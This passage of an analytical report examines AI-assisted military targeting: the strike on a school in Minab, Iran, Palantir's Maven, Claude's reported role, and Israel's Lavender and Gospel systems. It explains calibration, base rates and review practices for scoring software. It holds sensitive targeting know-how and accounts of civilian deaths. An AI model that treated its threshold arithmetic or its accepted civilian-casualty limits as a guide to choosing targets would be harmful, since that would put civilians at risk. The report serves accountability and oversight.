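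*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports, citing CNN's sources, that analysts updated some target records before the war but started with mobile targets and the most threatening sites, which left fixed locations largely unverified. That order was partly reasonable, since a missile launcher can move within an hour. But a building's use can change while its coordinates remain correct, and such a change becomes more likely the longer the record goes unchecked.

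### The note planners never saw and the warnings commanders did

Bloomberg and CNN describe two different failures, which later coverage often merges into one story of ignored warnings.

According to Bloomberg, the analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in the wrong place, so the planners and commanders choosing targets never saw the note.

According to CNN, commanders received alerts in the target-development platform that intelligence on some Iranian targets was years old and needed checking again, but senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of the three sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. "It was obviously old info," one source said.

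CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts can both be true. The alerts, as CNN describes them, concerned the age of the intelligence and did not mention a school, so a commander could have seen one without learning about the 2019 note. But such an alert is a reason to check the target again, and a recent image would very probably have shown the playground. One of CNN's sources also mentioned a separate tool whose finding never reached the main database, which supports Bloomberg's account unless Bloomberg relied on the same source.

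The two failures need different remedies. Connecting the databases would have shown planners the analyst's note, but it would not stop a commander from approving a record already marked as out of date. To prevent that, a unit needs a rule that blocks approval of an old record until a named person rechecks the site or signs a waiver giving a reason. Such a rule would have caught the Minab record even if nobody had written the note.

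CNN did not report how many targets carried alerts, and the published versions of its account do not make clear whether the Minab record itself had one. If nearly every file had an alert, the alerts would not have helped commanders choose which sites to check first, but they would have shown that the whole list was in poor condition. System logs would show how many targets had alerts, whether Minab was among them, and who dismissed each alert and when.

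American procedure also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which intelligence staff check the accuracy of the information behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested vetting, according to The Decoder. In July, 25 senators sent the Pentagon a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) that listed the unseen note and the bypassed warnings as separate allegations and asked for a plan to prevent a repeat.

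### What staff expected of Maven

Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag old information and contradictions in the intelligence behind a target. The officials could not explain where that expectation came from. If they are right, these staff had less reason to check the intelligence themselves because they wrongly believed Maven was doing so.

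No published account describes a malfunction in Maven, and the officials who criticised the staff's reliance on it do not allege one. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault and that it was not responsible for the underlying data. As far as anyone has reported, Maven processed the record as it stood, and the record was wrong. Published accounts do not establish whether the language model inside Maven helped propose the school as a target.

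People on both sides of the argument over AI have claimed more than this evidence supports. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former officers and people familiar with the campaign, and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the error. That could be true of software that compares a new image with an old one, but not of software that receives only the old record and has nothing to compare it with. Putting the blame on AI also goes too far, because the wrong label was years older than the American military's heavy use of Maven, and people had repeatedly failed to correct it. Maven's most likely contribution was to move the record through planning in minutes, which left less time for someone to doubt it.

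CNN's report makes the staff's expectation easier to understand. If the target-development platform did produce alerts about old records, staff could reasonably assume that Maven would show them too. The public accounts do not explain how the two systems were connected. If alerts were lost between them, an officer working only in Maven would have seen no warning and taken that to mean the record was current. A tester can check whether alerts carry over by picking a record that the source database marks as out of date and following it to the officer's screen.

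After the strike, Palantir reportedly added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. It looks for anything that would rule the target out and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. It has caught some anomalies, according to the one unnamed person who described it to Bloomberg.

That is thin evidence, and "some anomalies" doesn't tell us how many. A better test would run the function on target lists as they stood before the war, for sites whose true use investigators have since established. Testers could then report its sensitivity and precision in finding outdated records. Success on the Minab record alone would prove little, because the developers already knew about that error when they built the function. The buyer should also find out which databases the function can read. If it had existed in February but had no access to the tool that held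 the 2019 note, it would have found no conflict to report. Staff who once assumed that Maven checked for old intelligence now have more reason to assume it, so a unit should tell them what the function does not cover.

### The dead, the inquiry and the official response

Counts of the dead differ. The conflict research group Airwars identified 157 by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 26 school staff. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts the total at 157 to 168. Drop Site News, an investigative outlet, counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 of them children. Airwars' count of 157 is the most reliable minimum because outsiders can check each name. The state media's count of children alone equals Airwars' upper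 limit for all deaths, so the two cannot both be right.

Admiral Cooper of Central Command ordered the investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The general submitted a report in April. On 19 May Cooper told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October, people familiar with the plans said the Pentagon intended to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) relayed an article in The Atlantic, which noted that the government had still not given the causes of the strike. By early December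 there was no public sign that the report had been released.

A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. Officials told Bloomberg that the work had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon said publicly in October that the investigation was still going on. The 30-day period would not start while the Pentagon maintains that position.

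CNN's sources also say that commanders never ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the imagery and other intelligence on a strike. That stage had not begun by early July. An American official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it and that the two could not run at once, which one of the sources disputed. Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see the investigators' interviews, so people preparing new strikes from the same databases could not learn from them.

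The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first suggested that Iran had hit the school. In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." An administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians. According to *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, Cooper told Congress that the school lay on an active IRGC missile base. The satellite images count against that description because the school had its own walls and entrances, separate from the IRGC site next door.

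The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to conclude that this strike and another American attack on the same day amounted to war crimes. The mission said American forces had not taken every practicable step to confirm that the building was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

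### Four checks on an old record

The first check is when the record was last reviewed, who reviewed it, and what that person examined. At Minab, the date alone might have been misleading because analysts had reviewed the building several times after 2019. The question for the unit is when someone last confirmed what the building was used for. If nobody can answer, the record counts as unreviewed, even if someone opened it recently.

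The next thing to check is the date on which the satellite or aircraft took the picture. If an analyst adds an old picture to a file today, the file may show today's date. A force should set a maximum age for images of planned targets, with a shorter limit for sites near homes, schools or clinics. A record whose image is over the limit should not move forward until someone obtains a new picture.

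Conflicts between databases take more work to find because the systems may not be connected. Until they are, someone has to search each one by location, as a search for "school" would have missed this site's entry in the official database. The unit should also list the databases it did not search. If two entries disagree, the target record should show the disagreement until a named analyst resolves it and writes down why.

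In the last check, shortly before approval, an analyst compares a new image of the site with the one on file and searches public maps and local sources, in Persian as well as English. The school operated openly, and Semafor's sources say that analysts missed public information about it or failed to add it to the database. Nobody from Central Command's civilian-harm team, which the Pentagon had cut from ten people to one, reviewed the site. The analyst should describe the site before reading its stored label, because the inquiry reportedly found that the staff who handled the record were highly confident that it showed an IRGC facility.

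## Judging a prediction: scores, error rates and thresholds

The target record for the Minab school was out of date. Other entries in a target file are software predictions about things nobody has observed, such as that a shape under a tree is a rocket launcher, that a man belongs to an armed group, or that insurgents will attack a town next week. Such a prediction usually comes with a score. To judge it, a reviewer has to find out what examples the software learned from and how often predictions with that score have proved correct. The reviewer should also ask who decided that the score was high enough to act on.

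### Objects, people and events

Software learns to predict by training on past cases labelled with the answer. Labels for objects, people and events come from different sources and have different weaknesses.

| | Object in an image | Membership of an armed group | Future event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | People mark vehicles and buildings in images | An intelligence service lists known members | Someone records past events |
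| What a high score reflects | Resemblance to the marked examples | Resemblance to the listed people | Resemblance to conditions before past events |
| How to check the answer | Get a closer image | Find evidence the software did not use | Wait, then count |
| What changes in a new theatre | Background, weather, camouflage | Habits, phone use, what a contact means | Tactics, frequency, reporting |

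Object labels are the easiest to trust because two people can look at the same image and compare answers, but producing them takes a lot of work. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, says one algorithm may need 10,000 accurately labelled images.

A label for a person depends on an intelligence service's judgement. If the service lists the wrong man or mixes two men in one file, the software learns to look for more people who match that record. Such mistakes are also hard to discover afterwards, unlike a mistake about a vehicle, which an analyst can check with a better picture, or about a predicted attack, which either happens or doesn't. Once a man has been killed, nobody can question him about his membership, and the records may count him as a fighter only because the software scored him as one.

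Event labels exist only where someone recorded the event. If nobody reported an attack on a remote police post, the software treats that day as one without an attack.

### What a score means

A score of 0.8 means a probability of 80 per cent only if the software is well calibrated, so that about 80 per cent of cases with a score near 0.8 are true. To check this, testers take cases with known answers that were not in its training data, group them by score, and count how many in each group are true. The following example checks 1,000 trucks, using invented numbers.

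| Score | Trucks | Really launchers | Share that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.55 | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| About 0.75 | 300 | 165 | 55% |
| About 0.95 | 300 | 240 | 80% |

This software ranks the trucks sensibly, in that those with higher scores are more likely to be launchers. But its scores are 15 to 20 points too high in every group, so an officer who treats 0.95 as near certainty will be wrong one time in five. Testers can correct the display to show 0.80 instead of 0.95, but the correction will be accurate only if the trucks in the field resemble those in the test.

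To check event forecasts, the unit has to keep every forecast, including those that predicted a quiet week, and compare them all with what happened. Scores for people are harder to check. Analysts should judge a random sample from each score group, including the low-scoring ones, without seeing the scores and using evidence the software did not use. If they consult the same phone records as the software, they may agree with it only because they made the same mistake.

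### Why performance falls in a new theatre

Software that is well calibrated in one area can be miscalibrated in another where launchers are rarer, even if the images look the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one truck in ten carries a launcher in the first area, and that the software gives a certain truck there a score of 0.8. The image has raised the odds of a launcher from 1:9 to 4:1, multiplying them by 36. In an area where only one truck in a hundred carries a launcher, the same image raises the odds from 1:99 to 36:99, a probability of 27 per cent, but the software still shows 0.8.

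Success rates can also fall when things look different. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, because people there walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the software had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

The best-known comparison of Maven with human performance is from 2024. The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow. Developers have had more than two years to improve the models since then, and there appears to be no public measurement of the current ones, so the figures describe only past performance. They also leave out how often the software mistook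 other objects, such as tractors, for tanks.

The early record in Somalia shows why both figures matter. Special operations troops there found Maven's first algorithms useless and disconnected them. Later the software sometimes helped, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, adds that the software's detections were wrong more than half the time. Such a tool can be well worth having if a person checks each detection and discards the bad ones, but it would be dangerous if detections went straight into a target list.

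A unit arriving in a new theatre can measure the drop itself. If it checks 300 randomly chosen detections from recent local images, it will know the precision to within about five or six percentage points. It should repeat the check when the season changes and keep separate results for snow, forest and towns, because a good average can hide a bad result in one of them.

### Raven Sentry and what 70 per cent counted

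The fullest public account of a military event forecast concerns Raven Sentry, which intelligence staff in Kabul built in 2019 and 2020 to warn of attacks on district and provincial government centres. The withdrawal of American forces was removing the informants and aircraft that had supplied earlier warnings. Spahr, who took part in the project, describes it in *Raven Sentry* (2024).

The team took its labels from press reports, reasoning that an attack big enough to be reported was probably big enough to show up in commercial satellite data. For each past attack, analysts recorded activity over the preceding several weeks at mosques, religious schools, meeting places and known insurgent routes. They also gave the model conditions that raised or lowered the risk. Attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 40 degrees Fahrenheit (about 4 Celsius), the moon was less than 30 per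 cent lit, and it was not raining. The finished system monitored 17 commercial sources of geographic data alongside news and other public information, and several anomalies usually had to coincide before the risk crossed the warning threshold.

Its output went into weekly reports. One example was a warning of an attack on the Jalalabad provincial centre between 1 and 12 July. Such a warning might include a prediction of 41 deaths, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 27 to 55. Analysts then compared the warning with other intelligence.

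In October 2020 the analysts judged Raven Sentry to be about 70 per cent accurate. Spahr reports this figure without defining accuracy. It can hardly be the share of all days and places that the system classified correctly, because attacks on any one centre were rare and a program that never issued a warning would have scored above 70 per cent. That leaves either sensitivity (the share of attacks that had a warning) or precision (the share of warnings that came true). Spahr writes that in testing the model showed "sensitivity and alignment" to more than 41 attacks, which fits sensitivity better but is not conclusive.

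If 70 per cent was the sensitivity, the number of false warnings is still missing. The team knowingly accepted some false warnings, and Spahr compares the tuning to cancer screening, which flags many people so as to miss few cancers. The test was also fairly small. A system that caught 29 of 41 attacks would have a measured sensitivity of 71 per cent, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 82 per cent.

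The length of the warning window also matters. If insurgents attacked a town at random, once a month on average, about a third of all twelve-day windows would contain an attack, so twelve-day warnings for that town would be right about a third of the time by chance. A fair test compares the system with that chance rate, or with what experienced analysts would have predicted from the calendar and the weather.

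Even so, Raven Sentry could suit its purpose, because the team treated its warnings as raw reports for deciding where an analyst should look, and a false one mostly wasted surveillance time. But a threshold chosen for directing surveillance is too low to justify an attack, and Spahr mentions that the forecasts also helped operators to position strike aircraft and other weapons. An inspector should ask whether anyone raised the threshold, or required other evidence, before a warning led to an attack. The American withdrawal in 2021 ended the experiment before anyone could see how well the model adapted when insurgents changed their habits.

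### One million people, 2,000 members

Members of an armed group are usually a small part of the population, so the base rate is very low when software searches everyone for them. For example, if a population of one million includes 2,000 members and the software has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, it flags 1,800 members and misses 200. The number of non-members it flags depends on its specificity, the share of non-members it correctly leaves unflagged.

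| Specificity | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,800 | 9,980 | 15% |
| 99.9% | 1,800 | 998 | 64% |
| 99.98% | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |

At 99 per cent specificity, about 85 of every 100 flagged people are not members. To reduce that to ten, the software must wrongly flag no more than one non-member in 5,000. A test on 1,000 known non-members could not confirm this, because software that wrongly flags one in 1,000 would produce only one false flag on average and might well produce none. The test needs tens of thousands of non-members and should include people who resemble members in some way, such as relatives, journalists and police officers.

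A supplier could describe very different systems as "90 per cent accurate". Here is what the phrase could mean for the same million people.

| What someone counted | What follows |
|---|---|
| Members that the software flagged | It missed 200, and the number of false flags is unknown |
| Non-members that it left unflagged | It wrongly flagged 99,800 people |
| Flags that were right | One flag in ten is wrong, and the number of missed members is unknown |
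| All people it classified correctly | It misclassified 100,000 people, whereas flagging nobody would be 99.8 per cent accurate |

The same arithmetic applies to SKYNET, a program that America's National Security Agency used to search Pakistani phone records for people whose movements and calls resembled those of al-Qaeda couriers. According to slides that The Intercept published in 2015, the records covered about 55 million phones. One version of the program missed half of the couriers and had a false-alarm rate of 0.18 per cent, which across 55 million phones is 99,000 false alarms. A refined version did considerably better. One of the highest scorers was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose work involved meeting militants.

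The statistician Patrick Ball told Ars Technica in 2016 that the agency had too few known couriers to train and test such a model, and that if it had tested the model on its training records, the error rates would be far too optimistic. The slides do not show that a score alone ever led to a strike, so they are evidence about weak validation, not about deaths.

### Lavender's labels and its 90 per cent

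The most detailed allegations about scoring people concern Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. They said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, most of them junior.

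The software learned from data about known operatives. A source who had worked with the team that trained it said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and Internal Security Ministry employees. Software trained on such labels will tend to flag other people who communicate like civil servants. Consistent with this, the officers said Lavender flagged police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives, as well as men who shared an operative's name and nickname and people using a phone that had once belonged to an operative.

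War also changed what the data meant. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that frequent changes of address and phone number were among the things that could raise a person's score. Such changes may be suspicious in peacetime, but one of +972's sources pointed out that Palestinians under bombardment changed phones constantly, lost them, or gave them to friends and wives.

About two weeks into the war, according to +972, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found it was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then approved sweeping use of Lavender. Because the sample contained only people already selected, the figure measures precision and does not show how many militants the software missed.

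Precision of 90 per cent is a better statistical result than it may sound. If 10 per cent of 37,000 flags were wrong, the software correctly left more than 99.8 per cent of Gaza's other residents unflagged, but it also put 3,700 people on the list by mistake. The Lieber Institute, a centre at West Point for the law of war, similarly concludes from the reported figures that thousands of civilians may have been misidentified.

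That estimate assumes that the sample's result held for the whole list, which is doubtful. One reason for doubt is that +972 first describes the 90 per cent as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", but later writes that the remaining 10 per cent were not members of its military wing. These are different tests, because Hamas governed Gaza and a clerk could be affiliated with it without belonging to its military wing. If the checkers accepted affiliation as correct, the precision for fighters was lower than 90 per cent.

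The army also moved the threshold. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". People just below the old threshold are less likely to be members than those above it, so lowering the threshold reduces the precision of the list. Suppose the 20,000 highest scorers had a precision of 90 per cent and the next 17,000 only 60 per cent. The full list would then contain 8,800 mistakes and have a precision of 76 per cent. An error rate therefore applies only to the threshold at which it was measured, and a unit that lowers the threshold needs to check a new sample of the people it has just added.

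The army did not attack all of the 37,000 people whom the software marked, so the number of mistaken flags is not the number of mistaken deaths. One source said that the mass bombing of junior suspects at home lasted only a week or two, mainly because the army wanted to save bombs, but others described a longer period.

### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject almost all of this. The IDF told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives eligible for attack. In a longer description from June 2024, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) maintains that an analyst always identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides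 on the strike. Its rules forbid relying on Lavender alone.

The IDF's denial that it scores people is hard to reconcile with an officer's public remarks. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He did not call it Lavender in the remarks +972 quotes, so it could be a separate tool that feeds the database. But three people familiar with the systems told the Post that Lavender itself gives each person a score. On the public evidence, the IDF did score people for likely membership of militant groups, whether or not the officer was describing Lavender.

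On human judgement, the IDF mostly describes its rules, while the officers mostly describe what they did, so both accounts may be accurate if units departed from the rules. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the accounts and notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes from the available evidence that the tools served speed more than accuracy, but accepts that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) likewise says of such software in general that its precise role in a particular attack is difficult to establish without privileged access.

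### Twenty seconds or five hours

The most disputed detail is how long officers spent on each case. B. told +972 that he spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by Lavender and checked only whether the person was male, usually by listening to the voice. The army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, since the armed wings had no female members. The check would catch the error if a militant's wife had his phone, but not if he had given it to his son or brother, which B. said was common. The 20 seconds did not include the separate review of expected civilian casualties.

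The Post's sources gave a wider range, from three minutes to five hours, for vetting a recommendation from Lavender or from Gospel, the system that proposes buildings. Before the war, two pieces of intelligence from human sources had to support a Lavender prediction. At the outset of the war, the requirement fell to one. "The problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work," one person said, and in some cases poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without any corroboration.

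Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) address the dispute in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how cadets respond to AI advice. They think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders accepted. They cite the Post for this.

The Post's reporting supports only part of that conclusion. Some reviews took up to five hours, so 20 seconds was not universal. But another of the Post's sources said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, which is the check B. described. This makes his account of his own work credible, though it should not be generalized to every unit or the whole war. The point about commanders is also compatible with very short reviews, because commanders decided how much review to require.

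The targeting centre had about 300 soldiers in the early days of the war. They could have vetted all 37,000 people on the list in just over six hours at three minutes per person, but would have needed more than seven weeks of twelve-hour days at five hours per person. Long reviews cannot have been the norm if the centre vetted most of the list in the first weeks, but no public source gives the number of people it vetted.

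The IDF's system logs could largely resolve the dispute if they record when an analyst opened each file, what else the analyst consulted, and when the approval followed. An inspector should ask for the full spread of review times by date and type of target, because an average could hide very short reviews. For example, one five-hour review and a hundred 20-second ones average more than three minutes.

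### Gospel and the supply of targets

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, looks for tunnels and rocket sites as well as buildings. The IDF says the system combines data from many sources and suggests objects "with greater potential of a military affiliation" for an analyst to research. Each suggestion is a prediction, even if the IDF does not call it one. The analyst must then independently examine the basis for the suggestion.

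According to the Post, Gospel is built on hundreds of predictive algorithms. One searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets, and reduced a week of work to 30 minutes. This use of machine learning is promising because the object is visible and an analyst can look at the photograph. Predictions from intercepted conversations are less reliable. Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish these conversations from ones about fruit. An internal audit also found that some of the Arabic-language tools interpreted important slang incorrectly.

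Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the system produced 100 a day. At that rate, analysts would need 730 times as many hours to give each target the same scrutiny as before, unless the software also did some of the checking. In November 2023 the IDF announced that Gospel had helped it strike 12,000 targets. These figures measure output, and there appears to be no public figure for the share of Gospel's suggestions that were correct.

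An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the daily reports to senior commanders did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from those of human sources. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told the Post. Under the older procedure, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources. A commander who cannot see where a finding came from cannot tell whether analysts did this or whether two algorithms had read the same intercept. Each target file should therefore include the algorithm's name and version, the score, and the evidence that did not come from software.

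### Who sets the threshold

People choose the threshold, and the right one depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which training data cannot determine. Suppose the score is a well-calibrated probability *p* that a man is a fighter. Let *v* be the value of attacking a fighter and *h* the harm of attacking someone who is not one. Leaving bystanders and the law aside, an attack does more good than harm only if *p* × *v* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *h*, which means that *p* must exceed *h* / (*h* + *v*). A threshold of 90 per cent therefore implies that the harm of a wrong attack is nine times the value of a right one, while a threshold of 50 per cent implies that they are equal.

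B.'s unit lowered the threshold on some days because it needed more targets, not because it had learned anything new about the people it added. Such decisions did not always reach senior officers. Another of +972's sources said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people on his own initiative to a tracking system that alerted officers when a suspect entered his family home. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he said.

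Sir David Omand, a former head of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong in Gaza, it was "because human beings have the wrong rules", not because machines were malfunctioning. He is right that people make the rules, and he was also warning against hasty conclusions about systems that outsiders had not examined. But his two explanations leave out bad training labels, which are neither a rule of engagement nor a malfunction. Software trained on examples that wrongly include civil defence workers will flag civil defence workers even when it works as its developers built it.

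Commanders also decide how many civilian deaths to accept, and nobody claims that Lavender or Gospel chose the number. Two of +972's sources said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect, without weighing each case separately. B. said the number later fell to five and then rose again. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told the Post that in 2014 the accepted figure was one civilian for a high-level militant. General Peter Gersten said the figure for a low-level commander was typically zero in the American campaign against Islamic State. The IDF denies setting such limits by category and says that it assesses each strike individually.

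When a target is misidentified, these limits allow civilian deaths that bring no military advantage. If 100 strikes have a precision of 90 per cent and each has an accepted limit of 15 civilian deaths, ten of the strikes hit the wrong person and may kill up to 150 other people.

Software helps estimate how many civilians are present, and that estimate has a threshold too. A soldier told the Post about a planned campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. His unit estimated how many people were still in a district by counting the phones connected to a nearby mast, then divided that by the number who normally lived there. If the result for a building was 25 per cent or less, the program showed a green light, and the case could go to a commander for a decision.

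The method missed people whose phones were off or out of power, and children who had no phone. If half the people present had no working phone and nobody corrected for it, a reading of 20 per cent would mean that 40 per cent were there. A district average also cannot show that several displaced families have moved into one building. A commander could not see these weaknesses from the green light. Human Rights Watch (2024) similarly found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

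*Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) recommends that Danish commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to act as a responsible commander should. For a scoring system, that information should include the precision at the current threshold, when and where the system was tested, and what counted as a correct answer. An inspector should ask for a dated record of every change to the threshold and to the accepted number of civilian deaths. Each entry should name the officer who ordered the change and give the reason, even if the reason was that the unit had run out of targets.

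## Checking answers and target lists written by language models

A language model is software that writes answers by repeatedly predicting what comes next, after training on very large amounts of text. Unlike scoring software, which gives each case a number that testers can later compare with the truth, it produces sentences, and its wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones.

In a fusion platform, a language model turns a question in ordinary English into database searches, summarises the reports that come back, drafts entries for target files, and ranks options. CSIS describes three of the tools in Maven. Maven Threads works on documents a user uploads, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can use an organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets staff build functions around a language model without writing code. Sean Batir, Maven's former chief technology officer at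 the geospatial agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can also take in thousands of detections from vision software and find patterns over time.

Maven Logic matters to an inspector because the instructions given to the model affect what it leaves out. If a staff officer tells the model to "list confirmed facts only", it may leave out every unconfirmed report, including the ones that cast doubt on the target. The target's file should therefore include the instructions.

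### One question, followed through the system

In 2023 Palantir published a demonstration in which an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield, receives information and proposed courses of action, and advances the plan in the same window. The demonstration showed planned features, not a fielded product. The example below follows the same pattern, with invented details.

On 20 May an analyst asks, "Which buildings in the northern district store rockets, and which should we attack first?" The database holds three reports on one warehouse.

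| Report | Date | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 March | An informant saw men unload long crates, "possibly rockets", but did not go inside |
| B | 20 April | A drone image shows a food charity's lorries at the loading bay |
| C | 2 May | An allied service, relying on the same informant, lists a "rocket storage site" |

1. The model turns the question into a search for buildings in the district that appear in reports from the past 90 days containing "rocket" or "munitions". Report B contains neither word, so the search misses the conflicting evidence.
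2. The database sorts the matches, and the platform passes only the best ones to the model, which can read only a limited amount at once. Report C comes near the top because its wording is close to the question. Report A only just makes the cut. If it had not, the one eyewitness account would have disappeared too.
3. The model writes, "Two recent reports place rockets in the warehouse." This leaves out the word "possibly", the fact that both reports come from one informant, and the eleven weeks since he saw the crates.
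4. The model fills in a draft target file. The function is "rocket storage", and the latest information is dated 2 May, when the allied service wrote its summary.
5. The model ranks the warehouse third of 40 sites because a rocket store would be important. The rank reflects how much the site would matter if the record were true, but an officer may also take it as a sign that the record is sound.

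A reviewer who opens reports A and C can recover everything lost in steps 3 and 4. Report B is harder to recover because the draft cites only what the search found. Better summarising would not help, since the model never received report B. The reviewer therefore needs to see the search terms, the area and dates searched, the number of matches, and how many of them reached the model.

### Did Claude propose targets in Iran?

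Anthropic's model Claude powered Maven's language functions when the Iran campaign began. Accounts differ on its role in targeting, partly because journalists use "generate", "identify" and "process" for different acts.

Discussing the campaign in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that language models "aren't finding the targets through computer vision" but speed up the steps that lead to a decision. A Bloomberg journalist told NPR much the same, according to an excerpt reproduced in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*. The journalist said Claude can help with everything short of sign-off, including planning courses of action and pairing weapons with targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) goes further, arguing that Claude is an add-on that coordinates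 Maven's other parts and does not directly recommend targets.

Other reports give Claude a larger role. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "target identification", intelligence assessments and simulated battles. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, cites a Washington Post report that Maven was generating and prioritising targets. The Decoder makes the strongest claim, that Claude "suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one".

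The Decoder's number may be wrong. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets that day. If Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets and those were the ones struck, officers rejected almost none of its suggestions. More likely, someone reported a count of strikes as a count of suggestions.

Much of the remaining disagreement could be about what it means to "generate" a target list. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use Maven with Claude to generate lists of, say, radar stations or missile batteries and rank them by importance. That may mean only that the software filters and sorts existing records. Former officers told Semafor that planned targets such as the Minab school site probably came from a list that people had compiled over decades.

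A Central Command spokesperson told Manson that AI tools help to generate "points of interest", which could be targets under another name. Manson also recounts that in 2022, American officers who passed locations to Ukraine used a similar term, "points of information", to stay just short of the legal definition of a target.

The public evidence supports the claim that Claude helped to analyse, summarise and rank targets. It does not establish that Claude identified targets that neither a person nor a vision model had already recorded. Batir describes models finding patterns in thousands of detections, which suggests that a language model could identify such targets, especially moving ones, but Batir was not describing a particular strike.

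Ranking still matters. If a command has 5,000 sites on file and can strike 1,000 on the first day, the ranking influences which sites it attacks and which files staff check first. An inspector can tell whether the model ranked or proposed a site by comparing the log times of the target record's creation and the model's first mention of the site. The inspector should also check where the site ranked and whether anyone changed its rank.

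### From 1,000 targets a day to 5,000

Manson reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026).

The account does not define "process", which could mean displaying a detection, completing a target file, or taking a target through to approval. The figure of 5,000 is at most a capacity, because American forces struck far fewer targets per day in Iran.

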